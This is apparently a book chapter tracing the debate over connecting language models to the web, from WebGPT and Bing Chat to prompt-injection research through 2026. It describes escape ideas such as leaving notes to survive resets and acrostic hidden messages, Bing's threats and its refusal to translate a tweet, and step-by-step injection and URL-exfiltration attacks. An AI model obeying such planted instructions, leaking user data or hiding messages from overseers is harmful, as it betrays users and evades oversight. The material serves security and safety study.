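The longest argument about WebGPT took place on LessWrong in August 2022, in the comments on another post by Hilton, about misconceptions about OpenAI. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, described WebGPT as approximately "reinforcement learning on the internet". He didn't think connecting GPT-3 to the web was risky at the model's level of ability at the time. But he thought this was about the worst direction AI research could take in terms of immediate risks, and that the project's main effect would be to get more people to pursue it. He believed Adept, a startup building models that operate software, was already doing something similar.

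Habryka objected to training an AI in a setting that strongly rewards agency and is full of permanent side effects, though he said he wouldn't describe the problem as letting AI out of the box. When researchers train a model to play a computer game, they can reset the game after a mistake and inspect everything the model did to it, but they can't reset the web or check every consequence of a click. Reinforcement learning also works by trial and error, so a model in training does many things that nobody would want from the finished product.

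This description of WebGPT was partly wrong, since the best version used no reinforcement learning. But OpenAI did train other versions with reinforcement learning and live web access, and Habryka was mostly worried about what would come next. Later events gave this worry some support. In a comment in August 2026, Willison inferred from OpenAI's timeline that an unreleased model's accidental attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had happened during a training run.

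Habryka then turned to Hilton's argument about the burdens of boxing, which he said he didn't understand at all. As he read it, Hilton had argued that even a little access would let capable models do great harm, so developers would have to restrict access heavily, but they wouldn't because it was inconvenient. Habryka replied that boxing is burdensome and that OpenAI's main job was to set an example by accepting such burdens.

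Hilton thought mild restrictions achieve so little that their drawbacks are hard to justify, so it was a little unfair to read him as simply finding them inconvenient. Habryka's better reply was that even mild restrictions help, because they make it harder for an AI to form an accurate picture of the outside world and to learn how to manipulate people. If Habryka was right, each restriction improves safety a little, and Hilton was wrong to say that access must be "heavily restricted" before anyone benefits.

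Habryka agreed that it's reasonable to look for risky behaviour early. He wanted researchers who did so to use strong safeguards and make very clear that this kind of research should soon stop. He thought the WebGPT team had not made that clear.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who by then ran the non-profit Alignment Research Center, answered that web access was the wrong thing to restrict. Developers can make AI useful with a more intelligent model that has little access or a less intelligent one that has more, and Christiano preferred the second. He thought most of the risk of catastrophe came from models that pursue their aims in ways people don't understand, or that only pretend to share their developers' goals, and that making models smarter brings both closer. In his view, withholding the web makes AI a tiny bit safer but much less useful, and developers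 will then try to recover that usefulness by building a smarter model.

WebGPT's results give this some support. Nakano and colleagues found that every version of WebGPT beat every version of GPT-3 on TruthfulQA. Even the smallest WebGPT, with 760 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), was more truthful than the largest GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no web access. Web access wasn't the only difference, because the WebGPT models had also learned from human feedback. TruthfulQA also favors small models in this comparison, because GPT-3 didn't improve on it with size. Still, using web access in place of model size is the kind of trade Christiano had in mind.

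One commenter objected that intelligence isn't a single quantity. Developers might prefer an AI that is brilliant at its task but ignorant of everything that would help it cause trouble, and a box is largely a way to control what an AI knows. The objection is good in principle, but like Chalmers's proposal to keep human texts out of the box, it applies less well to language models, which have already been trained on those texts.

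Christiano also thought that a norm against web access could do harm. In his view, an AI smart enough to be dangerous with the internet would very likely be dangerous without it. Developers who believed otherwise might keep a hostile AI in a box and feel safe, until a single leak led to catastrophe. He compared this to turning your back on someone holding a knife. He thought developers should build an AI that wouldn't stab them, or not build one at all, and called insisting that all the knives be plastic "a pretty lame norm". He accepted that extra layers of protection are worthwhile, but thought web access gave an AI little power to do harm compared with the other opportunities it needs to be useful.

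He also welcomed experiments like WebGPT because, if a successor model learned to cheat for a higher score, as in the Wikipedia example, people would learn a lot from the failure and it would do almost no direct harm. He admitted that his view would be very different if the project posed a real danger, and suggested a threshold of 0.1% of the total risk from OpenAI's activities.

Habryka thought 1% was a more reasonable starting estimate, since the project used 4 or 5% of OpenAI's research staff. Christiano was counting only the direct risk, which he thought came overwhelmingly from training smarter models and releasing them to the public. He said he would move towards Habryka's way of counting if they included indirect effects, such as helping OpenAI to raise money. The tenfold difference between their estimates is therefore weak evidence of how much they disagreed about the danger of browsing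 itself.

Christiano pointed out that WebGPT's reinforcement learning rewards came from human judgements of its answers and browsing, not from what happened on the internet weeks later. Rewarding a model for distant consequences gives it an incentive to change the world, while WebGPT's training gave it an incentive only to get a good rating. As the Wikipedia example shows, though, changing the world can be a way to do that.

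### Memory, and whether anyone relied on boxes

Habryka replied that many plans for controlling advanced AI do depend on boxes. He recalled proposals to make AIs compete with and inform on each other, to reset them regularly and to deny them any lasting memory. Resetting an AI is useful because it erases whatever the AI was planning. He argued that it becomes nearly impossible to stop an AI with direct internet access from persisting between runs. It could, for example, leave a note on a web page and find it after the reset.

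Habryka's objection depends on the AI having somewhere to write. WebGPT lost its memory after every command, except for what the software recorded for it, and it had no forms in which to leave a message. BlenderBot 2 had less access to the web but more memory, which Facebook had built in. The objection therefore applies mainly to models that have write access or that find a site where opening a link stores something. This is a reason to treat the step from reading to writing as a large one, and Hilton drew his bright line roughly there.

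Christiano answered that the AIs in such plans would have much better ways to cause trouble than the internet, because they would have access to the developer's internal systems and would help improve their own successors. Constraining them tightly enough to prevent this would make them so much less useful that developers would end up building smarter ones. In his view, a revolt would be difficult mostly because other AIs were present, and locked boxes would contribute little.

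Another participant couldn't think of anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic who was interested in extensive boxing. Habryka responded with a passage from OpenAI's latest statement on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. It said that language models could help with alignment research without needing unrestricted access to the internet. Habryka thought this was obviously a plan to limit what such models could influence. The other participant thought the plan might be to keep the model away from the internet during training so that it would turn out well, and to connect it later. The passage fits either reading. A lab's policy on which models could have which kinds of access would have answered the question, but nobody in the exchange produced one.

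They also disagreed about whether WebGPT would speed up AI. Habryka considered it some of the most accelerating work he had seen, partly because it could make AI much more profitable. Christiano thought acceleration came mostly from products that attract investment and from making models bigger. He conceded that the best case against WebGPT was that it was a cool thing to do with AI and might draw more people in. He could imagine this making its publication harmful on balance, but he didn't believe it did. The commenter who had just discovered Facebook's paper saw it as some evidence against Habryka, since OpenAI had followed another company. But BlenderBot 2 couldn't click on anything, so it set a precedent only for searching.

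Christiano had a stake in the matter, since Nakano and colleagues thank him and Beth Barnes for suggesting the project. He said he had told the team early on that the case for risk seemed very weak. He believed the project probably wouldn't have gone ahead if someone had made a convincing case that it was harmful, but in the same comment he worried that OpenAI would do risky things in other cases despite good arguments against them. His stake doesn't weaken his reasons, but in 2022 most of the people who judged WebGPT's risk to be tiny had proposed or built it.

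### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Researchers could have tested the Wikipedia prediction at the time by training a model in a sandbox with a copy of Wikipedia that had a working edit form, then counting the model's edits. They could also have removed the forms and added a few badly built links to measure how often a model changes something with GET requests alone. Either experiment would have cost far less than building WebGPT, and neither would have touched a real website.

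Christiano's trade-off is harder to test, but it can be done. Researchers could take a weaker model with web access and a stronger one without it, chosen to be about equally useful, and compare how well they perform dangerous tasks. They could also compare a single model's performance with and without web access. Such tests would reveal little about models that hide their abilities or intentions, which were the ones that worried him most. Researchers will know the length of Hilton's in-between period only once a model has shown that it can break out of a well-built sandbox, and the precedents will already exist by then.

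WebGPT's influence on other developers will remain a matter of opinion, because nobody can test what they would have done without it. Other companies later connected their models to the web, but they had commercial reasons to do so anyway.

Experiments cannot determine how much usefulness a developer should give up for a small reduction in a very large risk, or whether OpenAI should have made that sacrifice when its competitors might not. Christiano's claim that early failures do almost no harm also contains a value judgement, because the developer learns from such a failure while some of the harm may fall on a website owner who was not consulted.

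## Bing Chat and ChatGPT plugins bring the question to the public, 2023

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and opened a waiting list. The chatbot could search the web during a conversation. It ran on a new OpenAI model that Microsoft later identified as GPT-4. By May, users had held more than half a billion chats with it, according to Microsoft (2023). The argument over WebGPT had mostly stayed on one forum, but the argument over Bing's chatbot reached the newspapers, partly because the chatbot had insulted a reporter.

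### What Bing Chat did

Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* explains that a component called Bing Orchestrator wrote a series of search queries for each conversation, ran them on Bing and gave the model the results. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the model then based its reply on the user's message, the recent conversation, Microsoft's standing instructions and the top search results.

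Early users found that the chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, its internal codename, and that its replies could turn nasty. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, collected screenshots in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023). After Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, posted the chatbot's confidential rules on Twitter, Bing found out and told him, "My rules are more important than not harming you." When another user asked where the new Avatar film was showing, Bing insisted that the year was 2022 and scolded the user for not being "a good user". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz added more cases in *AI #1* (2023), in which Bing declared its love for a New York Times reporter, compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler, and claimed to have spied on Microsoft's developers through their webcams.

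Microsoft's descriptions of the product include no way for the chatbot to reach a webcam. If the webcam story had been true, it would have shown that the chatbot was already acting outside its box. When Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, called the chatbot a girl, it objected and replied that it would block him and report him to its developers. Microsoft's descriptions don't suggest that it could do either.

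Microsoft had a filter on the chatbot's answers, but it sometimes removed an answer from the conversation only after the user had read it. Thompson watched a long answer about taking revenge on von Hagen appear on his screen and then vanish before he could save it. He later recorded his screen to preserve everything.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* attributed Bing's bad responses to conversations of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model, and to the model picking up users' tone. Microsoft soon limited users to five messages per chat and fifty per day.

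### A search the user had not asked for

In another of Hubinger's examples, a user pasted in a text and asked Bing to translate it. The translation may have been from Russian into Ukrainian, since Mowshowitz describes one from Russian and another account describes one into Ukrainian. The text was a tweet about Bing, and the user had cut out the part that gave this away. Bing ran a search and found the original ("It found out where I took it from", the user wrote), then refused to translate it.

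A LessWrong post called *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* treated the chatbot as a warning of worse to come. Its author thought people had overlooked a striking case in which Bing searched without being asked, understood that a tweet was about itself and took offence. A commenter replied that Bing might simply work that way, since it seemed to include most messages in some search. The author objected that the conversation log showed when Bing searched, and that it didn't do so for every message. The commenter still thought an oversensitive trigger could explain the search.

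Microsoft's account of the Orchestrator mostly supports the commenter. The user hadn't asked for a search, but Microsoft had built the product to write its own queries. This query went to Microsoft's own search engine and changed nothing that anyone noticed, and the operator allowed it.

I am more worried that the user deleted a fact to keep it from the model, and the model found it on the web anyway. Someone who wants to hide something from a model that can search has to keep it out of the search index as well as the prompt, which is very hard if it has already been on Twitter.

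### The stored-copy defence

The fire-alarm post quoted a joke Yudkowsky made about these events. In it, people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can, used to tell him not to be ridiculous, because once AIs showed signs of agency or of seeing humans as threats, "their sensible makers won't connect them to the Internet". He wrote that what actually happened was "lol this would make a great search engine".

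The joke is a little unfair to his opponents. In 2012, Karnofsky had already imagined a safe tool that could query Google, and in 2022 Christiano had argued that web access was the wrong thing to restrict. Microsoft also connected the model to search before the public saw any of these signs, so its later response is a better test. It shortened the conversations and kept the search. That may even have been the right choice, because Thompson found that a search tended to bring back the ordinary, polite Bing, so cutting off the web might have given users more of Sydney.

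The fire-alarm post also reported speculation, in Microsoft's defence, that Bing Chat had no connection to the internet and could only read Bing's stored copy of it. The author called this a sensible safety strategy but wondered whether it was good enough.

That description of the chatbot's searches seems to have been roughly right. Bing Chat was in one respect more tightly boxed than the research models before it, because its queries went to the company that ran it. BlenderBot 2 and WebGPT sent their queries to an outside company, and WebGPT also followed links on live websites.

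Besides the stored copy, the chatbot could read the page a user had open in Microsoft's Edge browser. Microsoft had built it into a sidebar there, where it could summarise a page such as a long financial report. The user's browser had already fetched the page, so the chatbot still didn't need to contact a website. But it could read pages that Bing had never indexed, including ones behind a password, and such a page might contain a prompt injection.

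The defence also leaves out the chatbot's answers. Half a billion chats give the system many chances to affect the outside world, even if most of them are about everyday matters such as restaurants. Bing Chat was what Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom called an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, with a search engine to consult. They had counted an oracle's answers as actions.

Microsoft said it used search results to give the model fresh information and reduce mistakes. The company hadn't promised that this would prevent escape, so it was a mistake to credit it with a safety strategy for that purpose. Within a week of the launch, Microsoft was collecting requests for flight bookings and email. In May, three months after the launch, it announced that Bing would soon book restaurant tables through OpenTable and that Edge would find and play a film the user wanted. Even if the stored copy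 had confined the model until then, Microsoft was planning to let it act beyond that copy.

### Two ways to write

A commenter on the fire-alarm post pointed out that even a chatbot that only reads can affect the world, and suggested two "subtle ways" Bing did so.

People copied Bing's more striking answers onto other web pages, where Bing could later find them. In theory, it could hide a message to itself in such an answer. The commenter tested this by asking Bing to hide the word "potato" in an explanation of how aeroplanes fly. Bing wrote five sentences and said that their first letters spelled the word backwards, but the sentences began with A, T, T, T and T. When the commenter asked Bing to list the letters, it gave "O for The" and "P for The".

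Bing couldn't do it, but the method is sound. If each sentence can start with any of the 26 letters, six sentences can carry up to 28 bits, almost enough for the nine-digit passport number in the earlier example. Another test, with GPT-4 on OpenAI's website, went much better. Bing's lack of skill was therefore a weak defence, likely to get weaker with each new model. The rest of the scheme was harder, because somebody had to copy the answer without rewording it, and the chatbot in a later conversation had to find it, suspect that it held a message and know how to read it.

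The other mark was in the user's search history, where Microsoft stored the queries that Bing wrote. The commenter imagined a bug that made the history page run these queries as code, which would let Bing execute programs by searching. The worry was reasonable, since careless websites do sometimes run text they should only display. But the commenter had no evidence of such a bug and thought Microsoft had built both features well.

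The search history was a poor form of memory for Bing. It belonged to one user's account, so Bing could not access it in a new conversation with somebody else. Bing might have read its old queries if the user had opened the history page in Edge and asked the sidebar about it, but that would have relied mostly on the user. The commenter's broader point was still good, because a query can leave something behind, and later cases showed that it can even create a public web page.

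### Did published conversations give Bing a memory?

Bing Chat sometimes claimed a memory it didn't have. It told a user called Adam that he was its favourite and that it always remembered him. When he challenged this, it produced summaries of their conversations at Halloween, Veterans Day and Christmas, all dated before he could have used it. In another case Mowshowitz describes, it found it couldn't recall earlier conversations and asked the user for help.

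But Bing Chat could look itself up on the web. When Thompson asked about von Hagen, it said that he had recently tweeted the rules of Bing Chat, "which is codenamed Sydney". The journalist Benj Edwards reported in *AI-powered Bing Chat loses its mind when fed Ars Technica article* (2023) that it could also read and analyse news coverage of itself. It dismissed one article as a hoax by someone who wanted to harm it. In both cases, information from an earlier conversation had reached a later one through the web.

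This might have made the chatbot's behaviour worse over time. People publish the strangest conversations, so when a user asks Bing about Sydney, the search results fill its prompt with strange examples. The model may imitate them, which gives the user something even stranger to publish. In a comment that Mowshowitz reprinted, Branwen thought Bing's behaviour was partly due to unpredictable search results in the prompt, along with hurried training. In Thompson's experience, however, searches tended to end the Sydney persona. Nobody seems to have measured which effect was stronger.

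Even if the loop was real, it was far from what Habryka had feared in 2022, an AI that leaves itself a note on a web page and finds it after a reset. Users and journalists chose which of Bing's conversations survived, and in a new conversation Bing had no reason to search for old ones unless somebody brought up the subject. Bing could learn a lot about its past conversations from what people had published, and this might affect its replies, but it couldn't use those reports to continue a plan.

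Built-in memory would be much more useful to such a plan, and in May Microsoft said it was exploring ways to bring context from a user's earlier chats into new ones.

### The view that nothing new had happened

Some people who worried about AI didn't see why Bing Chat should worry them more. One commenter on the fire-alarm post said Bing was about as capable as one would expect from GPT-4, and that people could already get GPT-3 to play equally unpleasant characters. The commenter called connecting Bing to the internet "obviously stupid", but saw this as a reason to think less of Microsoft's and OpenAI's attitude to security, and thought people should have had a low opinion of that already.

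There is good evidence of carelessness. According to a press report quoted under *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing to integrate its technology without more training. Before the launch, Microsoft had experts test the system by trying to make it misbehave. Yet Microsoft said it learned more from two weeks with real users than from several months in the lab. For example, it learned that long conversations went wrong, a problem that a little testing could have revealed before the launch.

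I think the commenter was right about the danger from Bing Chat itself. But carelessness matters to the argument about boxes, because a box can't be more reliable than the people who run it. Most of the older thought experiments assumed a gatekeeper who was determined to keep the AI in, while Microsoft was trying hard to win users from Google.

*How good/bad is the new Bing AI for the world* reports the view that Bing was an excellent public lesson, because it threatened people and tried to seduce them but lacked the functions to hurt them. Someone replied that some people would instead remember Bing as a misaligned AI that the company had simply shut down, and conclude that there was "nothing to worry about".

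### ChatGPT plugins and their limits

In March 2023, OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to outside tools, which it called plugins. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* gives a safety reason for each kind of access.

The browser could search Bing and open live pages, but OpenAI restricted it to GET requests, much as it had restricted WebGPT. This ruled out "transactional" operations such as submitting forms, which OpenAI thought could go wrong in more ways. OpenAI said the limit reduced certain risks but did not eliminate them. This time, OpenAI also gave website owners a way to keep the AI from clicking on their links. The browser identified itself as ChatGPT-User and obeyed robots.txt, the file that lists what automated visitors should not access. It also limited how often it sent requests.

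The code interpreter let ChatGPT write and run programs in a sandbox without internet access. OpenAI blocked access to keep code written by an AI from having unintended side effects in the real world. It admitted that this restriction made the tool less useful and called it "the right initial tradeoff". A third tool searched documents supplied by the user or an organisation. OpenAI said this tool had no external effects, so the main risk was that it would show people documents they had no right to see.

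The last kind of plugin came from other companies and let ChatGPT take actions. Instacart's could order groceries, and Zapier's connected ChatGPT to many other services, including Gmail, according to The Decoder. OpenAI called these plugins a "safety-first method" of connecting its models to the outside world, though it wouldn't let its own browser fill in a form. This distinction has some merit, because a browser that can submit forms can act on any website, including a badly built one whose owner has never heard of ChatGPT, whereas a plugin offers only the operations that the company behind it has listed. Users also had to switch each plugin on.

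This works well for a grocer but much less well for Zapier, whose business is connecting services. Mowshowitz made this objection in *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box* (2023). He agreed that the limits on the browser and the interpreter were real, but pointed out that a user could get around them by switching on another plugin. OpenAI had limited each tool separately, but what ChatGPT could do depended on the most powerful tool a user switched on. OpenAI's testers had found that, without safeguards, plugins could send fraudulent emails and spam. Mowshowitz also reported that more than 80 unreleased plugins were already usable, because the only checks blocking access ran on users' own computers.

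Some of the alarm at the time missed these distinctions. Advisor Perspectives' *Elon Musk Wants to Pause AI* (2023) quoted a Microsoft engineer who had tried ChatGPT's new coding abilities and said it could "now make requests to any server on the Internet". According to OpenAI, its code interpreter could not do this, though a plugin that a developer had written for the purpose could.

Mowshowitz raised a good objection to his own complaint. Developers could already pay to use GPT-4 in their own programs and connect those programs to anything they liked, so plugins allowed little that was strictly new. He still thought plugins added risk, because they made such connections easy for people who couldn't program and got everyone into bad habits. The company behind the Wolfram plugin, which does calculations, also explained that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on when to use it, which he had missed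 at first.

This comes close to the line Hilton drew at training models on tasks that require real-world side effects. Training a model to use Wolfram doesn't cross that line, because a calculation has no such effects, but training it to order groceries would. OpenAI named Hilton as a contributor to the plugins.

In the short run, people mostly wanted tools that could do little in the outside world. In June, Willison noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly said that plugins hadn't yet found a market. Willison used the browser and the code interpreter every day, but hadn't kept using any plugins from other companies. OpenAI later withdrew plugins. This was weak evidence against Branwen's prediction that tools would turn into agents, though plugins may have failed simply because they were usually slower than using a company's own website, for example to order groceries.

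### Tegmark's warnings

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigned for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, took the matter to a wider audience in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023). He listed things that conventional wisdom said not to do with powerful AI, including teaching it to code, connecting it to the internet and letting outside programmers build on it. He said the industry had done everything on the list.

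His reason for the internet rule was that an AI should learn only the minimum it needs to help us, "not how to manipulate us or gain power". Like Chalmers's argument about what goes into the box, the rule came too late for GPT-4, which had already learned from human writing. Removing its search tool would have kept little from it except recent news.

Tegmark gave a different reason, about what an AI can do outside its box, on Lex Fridman's podcast the same month (*Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*). He described the danger as letting an AI go to websites, download things on its own and talk to people, and added, "oops we've done that already". He then retold Yudkowsky's joke about the search engine. The danger he described fits the plugins better than it fits Bing Chat, which talked to people but mostly read from Microsoft's own index.

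Fridman had just put Altman's opposing view to Tegmark, that companies should release AI early and often while it is still fairly weak, learn from what happens, and stop when they see signs of human-level intelligence. Tegmark answered with his list of what companies had already done, which doesn't really address the case for learning from early releases. Microsoft did learn a lot from releasing Bing Chat. The plan to stop is harder to defend, because it relies on a company recognising when to stop and then doing so. Bing Chat wasn't a fair test of that, since rudeness isn't a sign of human-level intelligence. But after its first public scare, Microsoft shortened the chats and carried on, and by May it had dropped the waiting list.

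A commenter on *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box* replied more sharply to complaints of this kind. The commenter argued that Yudkowsky had spent years persuading people that boxes wouldn't work, the optimists had believed him and stopped bothering with boxes, and now the AI safety community was shocked. To the commenter, it seemed strange to complain when "no one ever said 'this needs to happen'". Another commenter had suggested training an AI on data without humans or computers in it and studying it in a sandbox. Worried people had replied that the plan would fail against a superintelligence, but a few months later the same people decided it sounded quite reasonable compared with what companies were doing. A third commenter thought companies would probably have resisted boxes anyway.

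"No one" is too strong, because Habryka had publicly argued for boxes the year before, and the WebGPT paper had called for more proof of safety as models improved. But neither gave companies a definite rule to follow. Tegmark's list came much closer, but he published it after the companies had already done everything on it.

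## How web pages can steer a searching model and extract data, 2023 to 2026

Computer-security researchers were more interested in what other people could make Bing Chat do than in what it might do on its own, which was the focus of most of the alarm about it. Anyone can publish a web page, so a model that searches the web will eventually read pages by people who want something from it or its user.

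### Why reading is not passive

A language model receives its operator's rules, the user's question and the text of a web page as one run of text, and it has learned to follow instructions in text. If the page contains the words "send me your password", the model may therefore try to comply, whereas an ordinary program that downloads the page only copies the words. Developers can mark where the page begins and train the model to ignore instructions inside it, which makes the model less likely to follow them but doesn't guarantee that it won't.

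Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, compared processing text from an untrusted page to running a stranger's program. They called the attack indirect prompt injection because the attacker never prompts the model directly and only places text where the model will retrieve it.

Researchers tested Bing Chat through its sidebar in the Edge browser by hiding instructions in a part of a web page that browsers don't display. They played the user themselves. The instructions told Bing to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, but didn't say how. After answering a question about the weather, Bing asked whether the user had plans for tomorrow, and then what they did for a living. When the user said they were a journalist, Bing asked whether they wrote under their real name. Once the user gave the name John Smith, Bing recommended an exclusive online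 community, with a link that ended in the name spelled backwards, with one error. Clicking the link would have sent the name to the attacker's site. At the time, Bing ended a conversation if a user typed well-known tricks for getting around its rules, but the same tricks worked when they came from a web page.

The demonstration showed that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work, because Greshake and colleagues gave no success rates for Bing. Their page was also on their own computer, so Bing's search engine didn't have to find it. They ran their more ambitious attacks on a mock assistant with simulated email and web access. In one, the assistant fetched new orders from the attacker's server and started talking like a pirate. In another, it saved the hostile text in its long-term memory. After a reset it behaved normally until the user asked it to recall their last conversation,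 which infected it again. Habryka had worried in 2022 about an AI leaving itself a note to survive a reset, and this reset failed in the same way, except that an outsider had written the note.

Karnofsky had argued that a tool without goals has no motive to smuggle information out. That may have been true of Bing Chat, whose interest in journalists came from a web page. But anyone who writes a page the model reads can give it a goal, so its lack of goals of its own offers little protection. Willison (2023) called letting chatbots read arbitrary text from untrusted sources "a huge recipe for trouble".

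### How often the attacks work

An attack through a search engine has to get its page into the results and then get the model to obey it. *SearchInject* (2026) describes 104 cases in which a planted page reached the top five results, but its tests confirmed no hijack of either of two small models. Of 1,248 judgements, 48 remained unresolved. The small models may have been too weak to carry out the attacks. In five cases that first looked like successes, the model had failed to apply a simple cipher that the attacker asked for. This gives little reassurance about more capable models, which will be better at ciphers.

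Hostile pages are also common enough outside the laboratory for researchers to collect them. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by researchers at the AI search company Perplexity, examined about 1.1 million pages that a working browser agent had read over a year and that automatic checks had flagged as suspicious. The researchers ran three models twice on each page. In at least four of the six runs, 58,036 pages, or 5.3%, were classified as containing an instruction meant to divert the agent from its task. This percentage applies only to the flagged pages, not to the whole web.

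When Chen and colleagues showed agents these injections unaltered, the attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the agent. They then had another model rewrite each failed injection based on the agent's reaction, with up to 64 attempts per task. The success rate rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and between 78.81% and 95.41% against five other models. Changing an agent's answer was easier than making it change something in its surroundings.

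The low rates are for text that nobody had tailored to the agent being attacked, and the high rates are for an attacker who can rerun the same task after every failure. Real attackers usually can't rerun a victim's task, but they can open an account with the same product and practice on it.

Other tests fall in between. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that across 19 models, an AI judge counted 19.6% of attacks as successful, while a simpler automatic check counted 15.4%. These rates therefore depend partly on how success is judged.

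Finished products also did poorly in 2026 tests. Early in the year, University of Washington researchers found that in four of seven browsers with built-in agents, one page could steer the agent into reading data from another website, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026). Browsers have had a rule against this since 1995, but it restricts websites and not the agent, which can see them all. Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, reported that the security firm LayerX tested six AI browser tools and got all of them to leak data by presenting the request as part of a game.

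Filtering out hostile pages before the agent reads them is hard because the web is full of harmless instructions such as "click here to continue". The best general-purpose model in Chen and colleagues' detection test, GPT-6 Astra, wrongly flagged about 14% of harmless pages, which would mean about seven false alarms for an agent that read fifty harmless pages for a report. Some models could also recognise an injection when asked to look for one, but followed the same injection while working on a task.

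### What the developers measured

The lowest rates come from developers' own system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, describes 129 simulated browsing situations that the company had kept out of training. Anthropic chose situations in which the model always saw the attack. It allowed professional attackers' injections ten attempts at each and used a program to check whether they succeeded. The figures below are for models that reason before they act.

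| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Situations breached at least once, no safeguards | Situations breached with "auto mode" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, checks incoming text for injections and separately blocks outgoing actions that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both. Anthropic's Cowork product always checks incoming text, but the company didn't run the browser test with that protection alone, so the table doesn't show how a user without auto mode would fare.

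The Decoder reported that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection for browsers, while noting that OpenAI had admitted in December that it might never be fully solved. No breaches in 129 situations is a very good result, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3% in similar situations. This is the 95% confidence limit, which is about 3/n when a test of n independent cases finds no failures. The estimate also assumes that attackers keep using similar attacks. In November, *FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, reported successful attacks on leading models from every provider in longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio.

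Attackers can also try more than once. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one in a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time (1 − 0.953^100). The reported figure is lower, presumably because some situations resist attack however often the attacker tries. A low average success rate per attempt can therefore include a few situations where attacks often succeed and many where they almost never do.

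Models quickly became better at resisting attacks in 2026. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of tests in which the model operated a computer through its screen, and in 57.1% even with safeguards. By July, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in only one of 14 such tests with the same number of attempts.

Comparing companies is much harder because Anthropic and OpenAI report results on different selections of attacks collected by the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time in Anthropic's selection and 27.0% in the one used in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Opus 5's 2.0% on Anthropic's selection therefore can't be compared with GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% on OpenAI's.

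OpenAI's most impressive result is for its personal agents, called dots, which read their users' incoming email. In a hundred simulated runs, the agents received 50,000 emails, including 16,600 attacks, none of which succeeded. But a version of GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI uses to train its models, wrote the attacks, so they may have been close to what the agents had practised on. Human testers found weaknesses. OpenAI tightened its rules on when the agents must ask for confirmation, and judged the remaining attacks too laborious and hard to reproduce to justify delaying the launch.

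### How a web address carries data out

OpenAI no longer expects to stop every prompt injection. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that was written as a friendly follow-up to a meeting and got ChatGPT to collect an employee's details for submission elsewhere. The attack worked 50% of the time in testing. Recognising such text is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the context needed to check it. OpenAI therefore also tries to limit what a deceived model can do. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the model, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous under that influence.

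One such sink is the ability to open a web page. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives the example of an address on an attacker's site that contains "collect?data=" followed by private information. An airline's status page may use the same format for a flight number.

Suppose the traveller on her way to Lisbon has typed her passport number into the chat, and the model then opens a travel page with hidden instructions to load a picture from the attacker's site and put the passport number at the end of the picture's address. If the model follows them, the software around it sends a GET request for that address. The attacker's server logs the address even if there is no picture, and the attacker reads the number in the log. The traveller may notice nothing, because the model never mentions the number in its answer.

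This attack is almost as old as public chatbots with web access. In early 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI and Microsoft about the version that uses pictures, as he recounts in his Embrace The Red post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Microsoft blocked such pictures in Bing Chat that May. OpenAI added its first protection in December, and Rehberger later found ways around it.

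OpenAI's GET-only limit on its 2023 browser would not have helped, since this attack needs nothing else.

### Why a list of trusted sites is not enough

OpenAI argues that letting the model open only well-known websites is not a sufficient defense, because many of these sites redirect visitors. An address can begin with a trusted site's name and contain an instruction to forward the visitor elsewhere, so software that checks only the first site will approve a request that ends up with the attacker. A strict list would also block so many legitimate pages that users would get used to clicking through the warnings.

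Cases Willison collected show that the list of allowed domains can fail without any redirect. Salesforce's agent could load images from a domain that Salesforce had let expire, so researchers bought the domain and received the customer data. The email assistant Superhuman trusted a Google site that hosts online forms, which can save data sent in a GET request. Anthropic's Cowork could contact Anthropic's own servers, so an attacker could give the agent the key to the attacker's Anthropic account and have it upload the user's files there.

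In the last two cases the trusted company was trustworthy, but it also let strangers store data, as much of the useful web does.

### Checking the exact address

OpenAI's remedy checks whether the exact address is already public, rather than whether the site is reputable. The company runs a crawler that records addresses on the open web and has no access to anyone's conversations or accounts. The software lets an agent open an address automatically only if it appears in this record. Otherwise, the software directs the agent to try another site, or shows the user the address with a warning that it may contain information from the conversation.

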